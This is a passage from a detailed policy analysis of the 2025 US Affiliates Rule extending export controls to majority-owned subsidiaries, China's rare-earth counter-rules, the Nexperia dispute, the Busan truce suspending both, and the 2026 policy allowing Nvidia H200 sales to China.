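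Subsidiaries also inherited the FDP rules that footnotes apply to listed companies. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Company E owns 35 percent of Company G and has a footnote for military buyers connected with Russia or Belarus. Company F owns 15 percent of G and has the footnote that BIS created for Huawei. A foreign manufacturer selling to G has to check its product against both FDP rules. A component with no US parts could therefore become subject to the EAR because of a company that owned 15 percent of the buyer.

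The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents American companies that trade with China, asked BIS to narrow this so that a buyer would inherit the strictest terms, including FDP restrictions, only from an owner that controlled it and had its own footnote. The change would have spared companies in which a listed party was a passive investor. It would also have required sellers to determine who controls a company, which is harder than determining who owns its shares.

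### Unknown owners and strict liability

In many countries an outsider cannot easily find out who owns a private company. BIS addressed this with a new Red Flag 29, which applies when a seller knows, or has good reason to know, that a buyer has a listed or restricted owner. The seller must then find out how much of the buyer that owner holds. If the seller cannot find out, it must apply for whatever licence the owner's listing would require, unless a licence exception is available.

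The application must name the listed owner, describe the seller's checks and explain why they failed. If BIS finds that the stake is below 50 percent, it returns the application because the rule does not require a licence in that case. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that BIS had not explained how it would decide an application if it could not determine the ownership either.

A seller with no sign of a listed owner did not have to apply for a license. But the rule imposed strict liability, so the seller could break the law without knowing that a listed company owned half of its customer. BIS considered what the seller knew only when setting the penalty.

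Without strict liability, Red Flag 29 would have discouraged sellers from checking ownership. A seller that found a listed owner with a stake of unknown size had to stop, so a seller could have skipped the search, shipped the goods and pleaded ignorance. Strict liability removed much of that advantage, but it also meant that a seller could be liable even after searching carefully and finding nothing.

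### Exclusions and the 60-day licence

A restricted subsidiary could ask the interagency committee responsible for the Entity List to exclude it by modifying its owner's entry. The committee could also exclude all of a listed party's subsidiaries. In either case, the committee had to find no significant risk that goods would reach the listed owner. Its decision had to be unanimous, so any one department could block an exclusion.

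BIS also issued a temporary general licence, due to expire on 28 November, which Kharon described as a 60-day grace period for exporters. It covered only two kinds of sale. The first was to or within a country in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which consist mostly of American allies and partners. The second was to a joint venture between a listed party or its subsidiary and an unrestricted company based in the United States or one of those countries. A joint venture in Shanghai with a German manufacturer, for example, could keep buying American parts for two months. Willkie's *BIS Brings the 50 Percent Rule to Export Controls* (2025) pointed out that the licence did not cover wholly Chinese subsidiaries. For them, the restrictions applied at once, except to goods already in transit.

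The licence protected American and allied businesses from the sudden change while giving listed Chinese companies little time to stock up. As a result, the rule would at first mainly affect companies in China, which made it harder for Washington to present the rule to Beijing as a technical correction.

### Estimates of the rule's size

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated how many more licence applications it would receive each year:

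| Part of the rule | Extra applications a year |
|---|---|
| Subsidiaries of Entity List parties | 170 |
| Wider reach of the FDP rules | 5 |
| Subsidiaries of listed military end users | 30 |
| Companies owned by certain sanctioned parties | 55 |
| Reduction from the temporary licence, first year only | −10 |

These figures add up to 250, but BIS gave the total as 245. It also expected 35 requests for exclusion a year. It did not explain how it reached any of these estimates. At its standard figure of 29.4 minutes per application, exporters would spend a total of about 120 hours a year filling in 245 applications, not counting any time spent tracing owners.

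WireScreen (2025), a sister company of The Wire China that sells data on Chinese companies, found more than 20,000 businesses in China that the rule might affect, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. It counted companies in which listed or sanctioned parties held at least 50 percent, using its ownership data as of 18 October. The total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, so the number of working businesses must have been smaller, but WireScreen did not give that number in its announcement. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the 50 percent threshold.

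Kharon made its count in June, before BIS published the rule. It found thousands of majority-owned subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, compared with 3,396 parties then on the Entity List. Most were based in Russia or China or had parents listed under those countries, but hundreds were in places such as the European Union, Britain, Singapore and Japan. The count also included subsidiaries in the United States, which BIS later left out.

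In a later article, Kharon traced two such companies, Fasmoe Engineering Tech in Britain and Innovatech INT in Hungary, to Shanghai Suochen, a Chinese technology company. Both develop software, and Shanghai Suochen owns them through another company, DEMX. Neither was on any government list, so a British exporter that checked Fasmoe's name would have found no match.

Using WireScreen's count, BIS expected about one application a year for every 80 Chinese companies affected, even if nobody applied to supply the subsidiaries of Russian or other listed parties. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. Many of the companies no longer exist, and many others never buy anything subject to the EAR. Sellers who expect BIS to refuse may also drop the customer instead of applying, and a count of applications leaves out those lost sales. A low estimate of applications is therefore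 a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop.

WireScreen and Kharon sell the ownership data that exporters would need, so they had a commercial interest in high estimates of how many companies the rule affected. But BIS did not need to count those companies to show that the rule would be useful, and its own account of repeated new listings supports the view that there were many.

### The dispute over compliance

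Before the rule, a small exporter could check its customers' names against the Consolidated Screening List, the government's free search tool. BIS acknowledged that this list would no longer be complete. Exporters would also need ownership records, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expected many more of them to pay for advanced screening tools that mainly large international companies had used before. No such tool has complete data, and the law firm doubted that full compliance would be possible if BIS punished sellers for owners the tools had missed.

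The US-China Business Council told BIS that companies were already pausing or ending harmless sales, including medical products, because they could not determine who owned the buyer. It called the effect of Red Flag 29 a "license-or-halt posture". In October, during the federal government shutdown, ArentFox Schiff wrote that BIS was not processing licence applications. Until processing resumed, a seller that could not resolve the red flag had no practical way to go ahead unless an exception or the temporary licence applied.

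The council wanted BIS to punish only sellers that knew, or should have known, about a listed owner. Under its proposal, a company that had made commercially reasonable checks would be safe from penalties and could rely on the results for 365 days. The council also asked BIS to publish the names of the affiliates it knew about and to say what evidence of ownership it would accept.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already answered some of these objections in the introduction to the rule. It accepted that checks would take more time and money, especially where the listed owner was a private company. It pointed to commercial screening services and to companies' experience with OFAC, and said it might publish guidance on particular affiliates or add them to the Entity List.

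The request to publish known affiliates would have been easier to grant than the request for a safe harbour. BIS would have had to make clear that the dataset was incomplete, but exporters would not each have had to repeat the same search. A safe harbour would protect honest sellers, but it would also reward a listed company for hiding its ownership, since its suppliers could then sell to it without fear of a penalty. Strict liability makes suppliers wary of customers with opaque owners and gives those customers a reason to disclose their ownership, but it also penalises harmless companies in countries without reliable records.

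The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) recommended first that BIS avoid unilateral controls that disadvantage American industry. A Chinese subsidiary that cannot buy an American product may buy a foreign one that the EAR do not cover. This objection is stronger for ordinary goods with many suppliers than for advanced chipmaking tools, which few companies make and which the EAR usually cover through one rule or another.

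### Staying just below the threshold

Because the threshold is fixed, companies know exactly how much ownership to give up to avoid the rule. In BIS's example, A could sell one percentage point of C to a friendly investor. C would then have 49 percent listed ownership, and the automatic restrictions would not apply to C or D, although A might have as much influence over them as before. The Wire China reported that experts expected Chinese companies to find ways around the rule.

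BIS's main answer was that it could still list a company less than 50 percent owned by listed parties if it had specific evidence of a risk. The red flag for significant minority stakes was meant to make sellers cautious in the meantime. BIS also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower, although it thought a figure different from OFAC's would burden exporters more.

With a lower threshold, a listed company would have to give up more of its subsidiary to avoid the rule, but it could still do so by staying below the new figure. The lower threshold would also restrict more companies in which listed parties were ordinary investors. A test based on control would be harder to avoid in theory, but suppliers would have to assess shareholder agreements and family connections that they rarely see.

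A corporate group could also avoid the rule without selling any shares. The rule extended restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owned, but not to its parent or sister companies. If only one subsidiary of a Chinese group was on the Entity List, the unlisted parent could set up a new company and own all of its shares directly. BIS advised sellers to be careful with the parents of listed companies, but this again relied on sellers to notice the connection.

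Despite these gaps, the rule made evasion harder. Under the old standard, a listed company could avoid the restrictions by creating a wholly owned subsidiary to make its purchases. Under the Affiliates Rule, it had to bring in other owners, use an unlisted parent or conceal its stake. Each of these takes time or leaves evidence, though a determined buyer could probably manage at least one of them.

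### What the rule added for AI hardware

The rule added little to the controls on the most advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covered any buyer with a Chinese parent. It could still affect licensing decisions, because it applied a listed owner's license terms to its subsidiaries, and those terms most commonly include a presumption of denial. A promise to approve sales of a chip such as the H20 would therefore not necessarily have helped a listed company's subsidiary.

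The rule mattered more for the other equipment a data centre needs. Suppose the Chinese parent of the Malaysian data centre is on the Entity List and sellers need a licence to send it any item subject to the EAR. Sellers could generally supply the Malaysian subsidiary with American network switches, cooling equipment and ordinary servers without a licence under the old standard, but needed one under the Affiliates Rule. The subsidiary could often buy substitutes from other countries, so the rule probably just added cost and delay. Even a delay could matter, because accelerators are of little use without power and cooling.

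The existing controls had a larger gap for foreign-made chipmaking tools below the most advanced level, because the December 2024 FDP rule for these tools applied only if a Footnote 5 company was involved. A chipmaker with that footnote could set up a new company for its next plant, and toolmakers then had to judge whether the new company was really a separate customer. Under the Affiliates Rule, the new company inherited the footnote if the chipmaker owned at least half of it, so a toolmaker in Singapore generally needed a licence to supply it, even if the toolmaker had no reason to be suspicious.

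The rule kept the exemption for tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and other named countries, so it put more pressure on toolmakers in Singapore and Taiwan than on ASML or Tokyo Electron. American toolmakers had the least flexibility because everything they shipped from the United States was already subject to the EAR.

Spare parts and less advanced tools made up much of the new coverage. A pump or a valve may be an EAR99 item that most Chinese plants can buy without a licence, but selling it to a listed company may require one. The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* reported that the rule might affect factories making older types of chip. AI servers also need these chips to manage power and connect components. A plant may have to stop a production line if it cannot replace a worn part, so restricting cheap parts can do more immediate damage than restricting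 new machines.

Beijing had a particular reason to object to the Affiliates Rule, because Washington had bargained away its restrictions on chip design software only in July. The rule applied to listed parties from every country and did not mention the July bargain, but it could again cut off access to the software for chip designers that were unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies.

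## China's counter-rules, Nexperia and the Busan suspension

On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) claimed a similar power over goods outside its borders. It required companies anywhere in the world to get a licence from Beijing before exporting certain products that contained Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later, the United States and China agreed to suspend both sets of rules for a year. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker that the Affiliates Rule covered, and China had stopped the company's exports from its Chinese plants.

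### The six announcements of 9 October

The ministry published six announcements that day. Four were ordinary controls on exports from China, covering synthetic diamonds and other very hard materials, equipment for processing rare earths, five more rare-earth elements, and lithium batteries and their materials. The battery controls were due to start on 8 November (Mayer Brown, 2025). A fifth, Announcement 62, restricted Chinese technology for mining and processing rare earths, including help with assembling and maintaining production lines.

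Announcement 61 applied to trade between foreign companies. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* described it as the ministry's first use of extraterritorial jurisdiction over exports. The announcement covered two groups of products that matter to chipmakers. The first was strong magnets and parts that contain them, such as motors. The second was sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal that a machine knocks atoms from to coat a silicon wafer.

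On the day of the announcements, a ministry spokesperson said their scope was limited and promised to make licensing easier, according to *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), a report from the metals news service SMM.

### The 0.1 percent threshold

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025, English translation) sets out China's version of the de minimis rule. A foreign company needs a licence to export a listed magnet, part or target to any country outside China if listed Chinese rare earths make up 0.1 percent or more of the item's value.

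A motor worth $1,000 would reach this threshold with $1 of Chinese terbium in its magnets, compared with $250 of controlled American content under the usual US threshold of 25 percent. For some chipmaking tools bound for China, however, BIS is stricter than the Chinese rule because it sets no minimum.

The Chinese rule is simpler than the American one because the threshold and the content that counts towards it are the same for every destination. It is also much narrower, covering only goods on a short list and things made from them, whereas the US de minimis test can apply to almost any foreign product with controlled American parts.

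Whether the rule covers a finished machine depends on the machine's price. Under a model declaration attached to the announcement, any item that can be used independently is controlled if listed Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1 percent of its value. A $100 million chipmaking machine would have to contain more than $100,000 worth of them, which seems unlikely for most machines. But a Japanese company that sold magnets to a Dutch toolmaker would probably need a licence for the magnets, so Beijing could delay the machine even if the rule did not cover it.

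Each seller had to give the declaration to the next buyer and state the percentage of Chinese content. Suppliers use BIS's model certificate in a similar way, to tell customers about the FDP rules. Both documents make companies in the supply chain do much of the tracing that officials could not do abroad.

Foreign companies also needed a licence to re-export listed goods originating in China, whatever their intended use. This requirement took effect immediately, while the tests for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December. Exporters responding to medical emergencies or natural disasters needed no licence but had to notify the ministry within ten working days.

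### Technology, ownership and advanced chips

China's counterpart to the foreign direct product rule covers listed goods that a foreign company makes with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. In the original Chinese, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025) requires only that the technology come from China, although the English translation suggests that the goods must also contain Chinese rare earths. Under the Chinese text, a magnet plant in Vietnam that used a Chinese process on Australian ore would need a licence for its exports.

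BIS's rules extend further up the supply chain because they also depend on the machines in a plant, which the Chinese test does not. But Announcement 61 has none of the limits by destination, buyer or use that BIS sets, so a sale from Vietnam to Germany would need a licence, just as a sale to an American arms manufacturer would.

The 50 percent clause resembles the Affiliates Rule but uses ownership for a different purpose. BIS used ownership to decide whether a sale to a particular company needed a licence. In China's system the sale already needed one, and ownership affected whether the exporter would get it. The ministry would in principle refuse applications to supply parties on its control list or watch list, or subsidiaries in which they held 50 percent or more. The clause has no guidance on combining the stakes of several listed owners, which BIS had covered at length.

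Beijing also singled out advanced chips. It promised to review applications case by case if the goods were for:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- making the equipment, testing tools or materials for producing those chips;
- developing AI with potential military uses.

The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers are more advanced. Since 2022, BIS has used a similar threshold, 16 or 14 nanometres, in its restrictions on advanced logic plants in China. The US controls were meant to keep China from making such chips, while China's controls gave Beijing a say over supplies to companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that already made them.

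Case-by-case review may have been only slightly milder in practice than the refusal that military users could expect. The ministry did not define AI with potential military uses, and in the same announcement it told exporters to expect refusal for anything that might improve military capabilities. An official could therefore have put a large AI data centre in either category.

### Preparation before the Affiliates Rule

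The ministry acted ten days after BIS and used the same ownership threshold, which suggests retaliation. *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (贾, 蒋 and colleagues, 2025), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, draws on the ministry's answers to reporters and concludes that the measures were a targeted response to recent US restrictions. It also describes them as a further development of China's controls on strategic resources.

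China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and its regulations on dual-use items followed in December 2024. Article 49 of those regulations gave Beijing the legal power to control foreign-made goods ten months before the Affiliates Rule. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* identified Announcement 61 as the first practical use of that article.

The announcements would also have been hard to write in ten days, eight of which fell during China's national holiday. They contained technical lists, needed approval from the State Council (China's cabinet), and came with a form for companies. But the ownership clause is only a few words in brackets, so officials could have added it at the last moment.

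BIS's plans had also been public since June at the latest, so the ministry could have drafted its response before BIS acted. The most likely explanation is that Beijing had prepared most of the controls in advance and chose the date, and perhaps the ownership clause, in response to Washington. No draft from before September has come to light to confirm or refute this.

### Nexperia and the Dutch order

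Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The listing did not cover Nexperia under the old "legally distinct" standard. The Affiliates Rule extended it to Nexperia on 29 September 2025, although BIS had not named the company or accused it of anything.

The next day the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reported that the Netherlands had passed the law in 1952 and never used it before. For a year, Nexperia needed the government's permission to move parts of the business, dismiss executives or take certain other decisions, but ordinary production could continue. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes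 Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited "serious governance shortcomings" and the risk that Nexperia's products would be unavailable in an emergency.

Nexperia's European managers had separately asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, to remove their chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. The court suspended him on 7 October and took control of all but one of Nexperia's shares away from Yuching Holding, the company through which Wingtech owned them. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the court's doubts concerned conflicts of interest, Zhang's conduct and broken commitments to the Dutch government. Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*, the court's explanation of a ruling in the case, says Yuching kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and see the information given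 to shareholders.

China had already retaliated on 4 October, when its Commerce Ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe but sends most of them to China for packaging, so the ban cut off customers around the world. Mishra (2025) reported in *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* that by mid-October the supply of chips to European car factories was in doubt. A car plant can stop for lack of a transistor that costs a few cents, because parts from a new supplier usually need testing first.

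Wingtech tried to use the shortage to regain control. On 30 October it demanded that any deal to restart exports include Zhang's reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025). It did not get this. On 1 November the Chinese ministry announced exemptions for some of Nexperia's exports, without explaining how companies would qualify.

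On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited constructive meetings with Chinese officials and called the measures they had taken to restore supplies "a show of goodwill". Nexperia still had to tell the minister if it moved production resources or knowledge between its sites. In a debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a speaker for the Volt party accepted that the government had needed to intervene but criticised its handling as messy, and asked whether the act would have been enough without the court's decision.

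On 11 February 2026 the Dutch court ordered an investigation into mismanagement at Nexperia and kept its earlier measures in place, including Zhang's suspension (Reuters, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia, upholds previous decisions*, 2026). The governments had found a way to get the chips moving again, but more than three months after the Busan meeting, Wingtech still could not run Nexperia, which it owned.

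### American pressure on the Dutch

The most direct evidence of US pressure is a Dutch foreign ministry record quoted in the court's October 2025 ruling. It describes a meeting that June at which US officials said Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption from the coming restrictions. The Dutch government therefore knew more than three months before the Affiliates Rule that Washington objected to Zhang.

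This does not prove that Karremans acted because of the rule. In a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he attributed his decision to management failures at the company and described the court case as separate. The court also stated that his order played no role in its ruling. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) connected the case to the American rule, noting that Chinese ownership would expose Nexperia to it.

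The Dutch may have acted to protect Nexperia from the US rule. This is a plausible inference from the June meeting and the dates, since the order came a day after the rule. But the order only froze the company's structure and left Zhang in his post. Even the court's measures left Wingtech as the ultimate owner, so Nexperia would probably still have needed an exclusion from the US committee that oversees the Entity List. Karremans could also have feared that the rule would lead Zhang to move more of the business to China. In that case, the rule affected the timing of the order without any request from Washington.

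The shortage came from China's export ban, which followed the Dutch order. The US restrictions themselves probably did little of the damage. The temporary licence for allied countries lasted for all six weeks the rule was in force, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) noted, so Nexperia's Dutch operations could keep buying American goods.

The American ownership rule contributed to a shortage of chips, although it did not prohibit their sale. BIS's estimates of the rule's cost counted licence applications but left out disputes like the one over Nexperia. In 1982 Washington had put European companies in conflict with their own governments. In Nexperia's case, the Dutch government and a Dutch court acted against the company's Chinese owner, while its plants in China were subject to orders from Beijing.

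### The exchange at Busan

President Trump responded to the rare-earth announcements by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur in late October and worked out most of a truce. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and China's Commerce Ministry published an account of the terms the same day.

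MOFCOM described the exchange as a series of reciprocal steps. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and China would suspend its 9 October controls, each for a year. Both would also suspend their measures in a dispute over shipping and shipbuilding. The United States would remove a 10 percent tariff it had imposed over the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and continue to suspend another 24 percent, while China would adjust its retaliatory tariffs.

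The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), published on 1 November, listed far more Chinese commitments than the ministry's account. China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. It would end its investigations of American chip companies and allow exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume. The ministry mentioned farm trade and "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" but gave no quantities and did not name Nexperia.

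The two accounts differ most on minerals. The White House said China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It called this the "de facto removal" of controls China had imposed since 2023. In the Chinese account, China promised only to suspend the October measures and to "study and refine specific plans". Even with general licences, the controls would have stayed in place, and Beijing could have withdrawn the licences.

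The fact sheet did not mention the 100 percent tariff, but Washington did not impose it, as TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported. The deal left the US controls on advanced AI chips in place, and Trump said Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, would not go to China.

### What each government suspended

Both governments formalized the main promises within ten days of the White House statement. On 7 November, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), or Announcement 70, suspended all six October announcements. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November.

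Two days later, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025), or Announcement 72, suspended one clause of the minerals ban that China had imposed after the US chip controls of December 2024. According to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025), the clause had blocked most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and required stricter checks on graphite. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* identified the Chinese notice that put the tariff suspension into effect.

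| Government | What it suspended | Original end of the suspension | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | BIS final rule, November 2025 |
| United States | 24 percentage points of tariffs on Chinese goods | 10 November 2026 | White House fact sheet |
| United States | Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | One year from 10 November 2025 | White House fact sheet |
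| China | Six announcements of 9 October 2025, including the rules on foreign-made goods | 10 November 2026 | MOFCOM Announcement 70 |
| China | Ban on most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | 27 November 2026 | MOFCOM Announcement 72 |
| China | 24 percentage points of tariffs on American goods | One year from 10 November 2025 | Tariff Notice No. 10, as Morrison Foerster describe it |
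| China | Countermeasures in the shipping dispute | One year from the start of the US suspension | MOFCOM spokesperson's statement |

Most of the Chinese controls in the exchange had never taken effect. The tests for foreign-made goods were not due to start for more than three weeks, and Announcement 70 stopped the battery controls a day before they were due to start. (A Reuters timeline in The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists the battery controls as taking effect on 8 November, which the announcement contradicts.) The Affiliates Rule had already been restricting sales for six weeks.

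Announcement 70 did not suspend China's April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths. China also kept its earlier ban on supplying minerals to US military users. American companies could again buy gallium from China, but they still needed Beijing's permission.

In autumn 2026 the two governments extended the main suspensions by about two months. The US Affiliates Rule is now due to return after 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's October announcements are due to return after the same date, under a Chinese notice reported in Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension for gallium and the other minerals runs to 27 January.

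### Why a stay is not a repeal

BIS scheduled the Affiliates Rule's return in the same document that suspended it. One set of instructions removed the rule's changes from the EAR on 10 November 2025, and a second set restores them a year later without a further decision. BIS estimated that the extra licence applications would stop for the year and then resume.

If BIS had repealed the rule, officials who wanted it back would have had to write a new one and get it through the other departments. They could have done so fairly quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS issue such rules without asking for comments first. A stay differs mainly in that the restrictions return automatically unless Washington extends it, so Beijing has to keep giving Washington reasons to do so.

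The notice set an end date for the suspension that applies "absent a future extension". Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* read this wording as a sign that the rule could remain a tool in negotiations with China. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* warned that the administration might end the suspension early if relations worsened. China's ministry welcomed the suspension as an important step but said that the two sides would keep discussing what would follow the one-year period, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

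The old "legally distinct" standard applied again during the stay, but exporters could not tell what rule would follow. BIS did not consider the comments it had received on the Affiliates Rule in either the first stay or the extension. Companies had asked for a safe harbour and a list of known affiliates, and a year later they still did not know whether a revived rule would include either. They could prepare for the original text or wait for improvements that might not be made.

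### Leverage that worked, or retaliation that worked

Defenders of the exchange can argue that the Affiliates Rule gave Washington something valuable to trade. Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025) shows in its headline how widely the rule applied in China. By suspending it for a year, the United States avoided controls that could have disrupted chip plants and car factories around the world. It also regained access to gallium and germanium and kept its restrictions on advanced chips. Because it only suspended the rule, it could still threaten to bring it back.

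The case against compares the outcome with the situation on 28 September, the day before BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Neither that rule nor the October announcements existed then, and neither was in force after the exchange. On these measures Washington ended up where it had started, except that it had agreed not to use a rule that BIS considered necessary to stop listed companies from evading controls. In return, Beijing gave up restrictions that were a month old and mostly not yet in force. The exchange closely fits linkage theory's prediction that trading away one control invites retaliation against the next.

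The minerals clause is the best evidence for the more favourable reading, because it gave the United States something it had not had in September. But the deal also included tariff cuts and the withdrawal of a threatened 100 percent tariff, so it is hard to tell what China gave in return for suspending the Affiliates Rule. The tariff threat may have done more than the rule to persuade Beijing to agree. If so, Washington might have kept the rule and still obtained some of the relief.

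On export controls alone, the second reading has more support. China paired the Affiliates Rule with the October announcements in its account, and the White House included the suspension of both in the deal. Beijing's countermeasures also got results faster. The rare-earth controls of April 2025 took about three months to help reverse the software restrictions, while the October announcements brought a promise within three weeks to suspend the Affiliates Rule. Beijing had good reason to keep such measures ready, and in April 2026 it gave itself broader powers to retaliate against foreign extraterritorial rules.

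## The year of the truce, November 2025 to November 2026

Around the time of the Busan meeting, President Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would not go to China. Less than six weeks later he allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's most powerful chip from the previous generation. This was a far larger concession than letting H20 sales resume that summer. But a year after Busan, few H200s had reached Chinese data centres because Beijing was keeping most of them out.

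### The H200 and a payment of 25 percent

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if the US government received 25 percent, according to JD Supra (2026). He wrote that he had told Xi Jinping, who had responded positively, and that Blackwell was not part of the deal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now judge applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls of 2023 began. It also limits memory speed, which the 2023 tests did not cover.

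| Chip | TPP | Policy for sales from the United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limit is just above the AMD chip and well below the B200, so BIS seems to have chosen the products before setting the limit.

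Sellers must show that the sales will not leave American customers short of chips. For each product, the computing power they send to China may not exceed half of what they have sold to US customers. The rule also requires buyers to check their customers and the chips to undergo independent testing in the United States, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

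The testing condition also determines the route the chips take. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China have to go through the United States first because the new policy applies only to exports from there. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports and shipments from other countries, as Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) noted.

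The US government collects its money through a tariff when the chips enter the United States. On 14 January 2026, Trump signed a proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), under a law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. It put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). An importer would owe $7,500 on a chip declared at $30,000, but nothing under this tariff if the chip were going to a data centre in Texas.

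The tariff is legally more careful than the 15 percent revenue share for the H20, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and a tariff is not a licence fee. A challenger could still argue that a charge on chips that are only passing through the country is in effect an export tax. It is also odd to justify the tariff by the danger that imports pose to American security, since these chips will be re-exported.

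### Why the chips stopped in Hong Kong

In December, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips from stock by mid-February, according to a Reuters report carried by the Croatian news site tportal (*Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*). It also planned to add production capacity and take orders for it in the second quarter of 2026.

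Chinese officials had already held emergency meetings about whether to let in Nvidia's H200 chips. One proposal was to make companies buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips with every H200. By 13 January, the day BIS announced its rule, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a headline linked in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

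Beijing later decided to ration H200s. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers of the chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, to train AI models. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

In November Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong (published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 over the previous few months, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

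The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes since 2020. Any H200s that Nvidia lawfully shipped there had therefore already gone through an American laboratory and received a US licence, and the importer should have paid the 25 percent tariff. If so, the US government had collected its money, and the main remaining requirement was China's import approval.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price of a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still controlled. Reuters had reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complied with the US rules. The combined list price was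 over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card.

The H200 decision is hard to call a successful concession. It followed trade negotiations and was worth a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance, but the negotiations were with the Chinese government, which wanted a domestic chip industry more than it wanted H200s. A government has little reason to offer anything in return for something it then refuses to accept. Beijing may have placed some value on the choice, since it could admit chips for the training work that Chinese processors did badly and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and its competitors.

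Trump and Xi held two more summits in 2026, in May and September. After both, Beijing was still holding back most of the H200s and Washington was still controlling exports of Blackwell chips.

### Reports of an unwritten bargain

The United States promised in the Busan arrangement to suspend the Affiliates Rule, but the terms published in the White House fact sheet did not rule out other new technology controls. News reports described a wider understanding that the United States would add no important technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying minerals.

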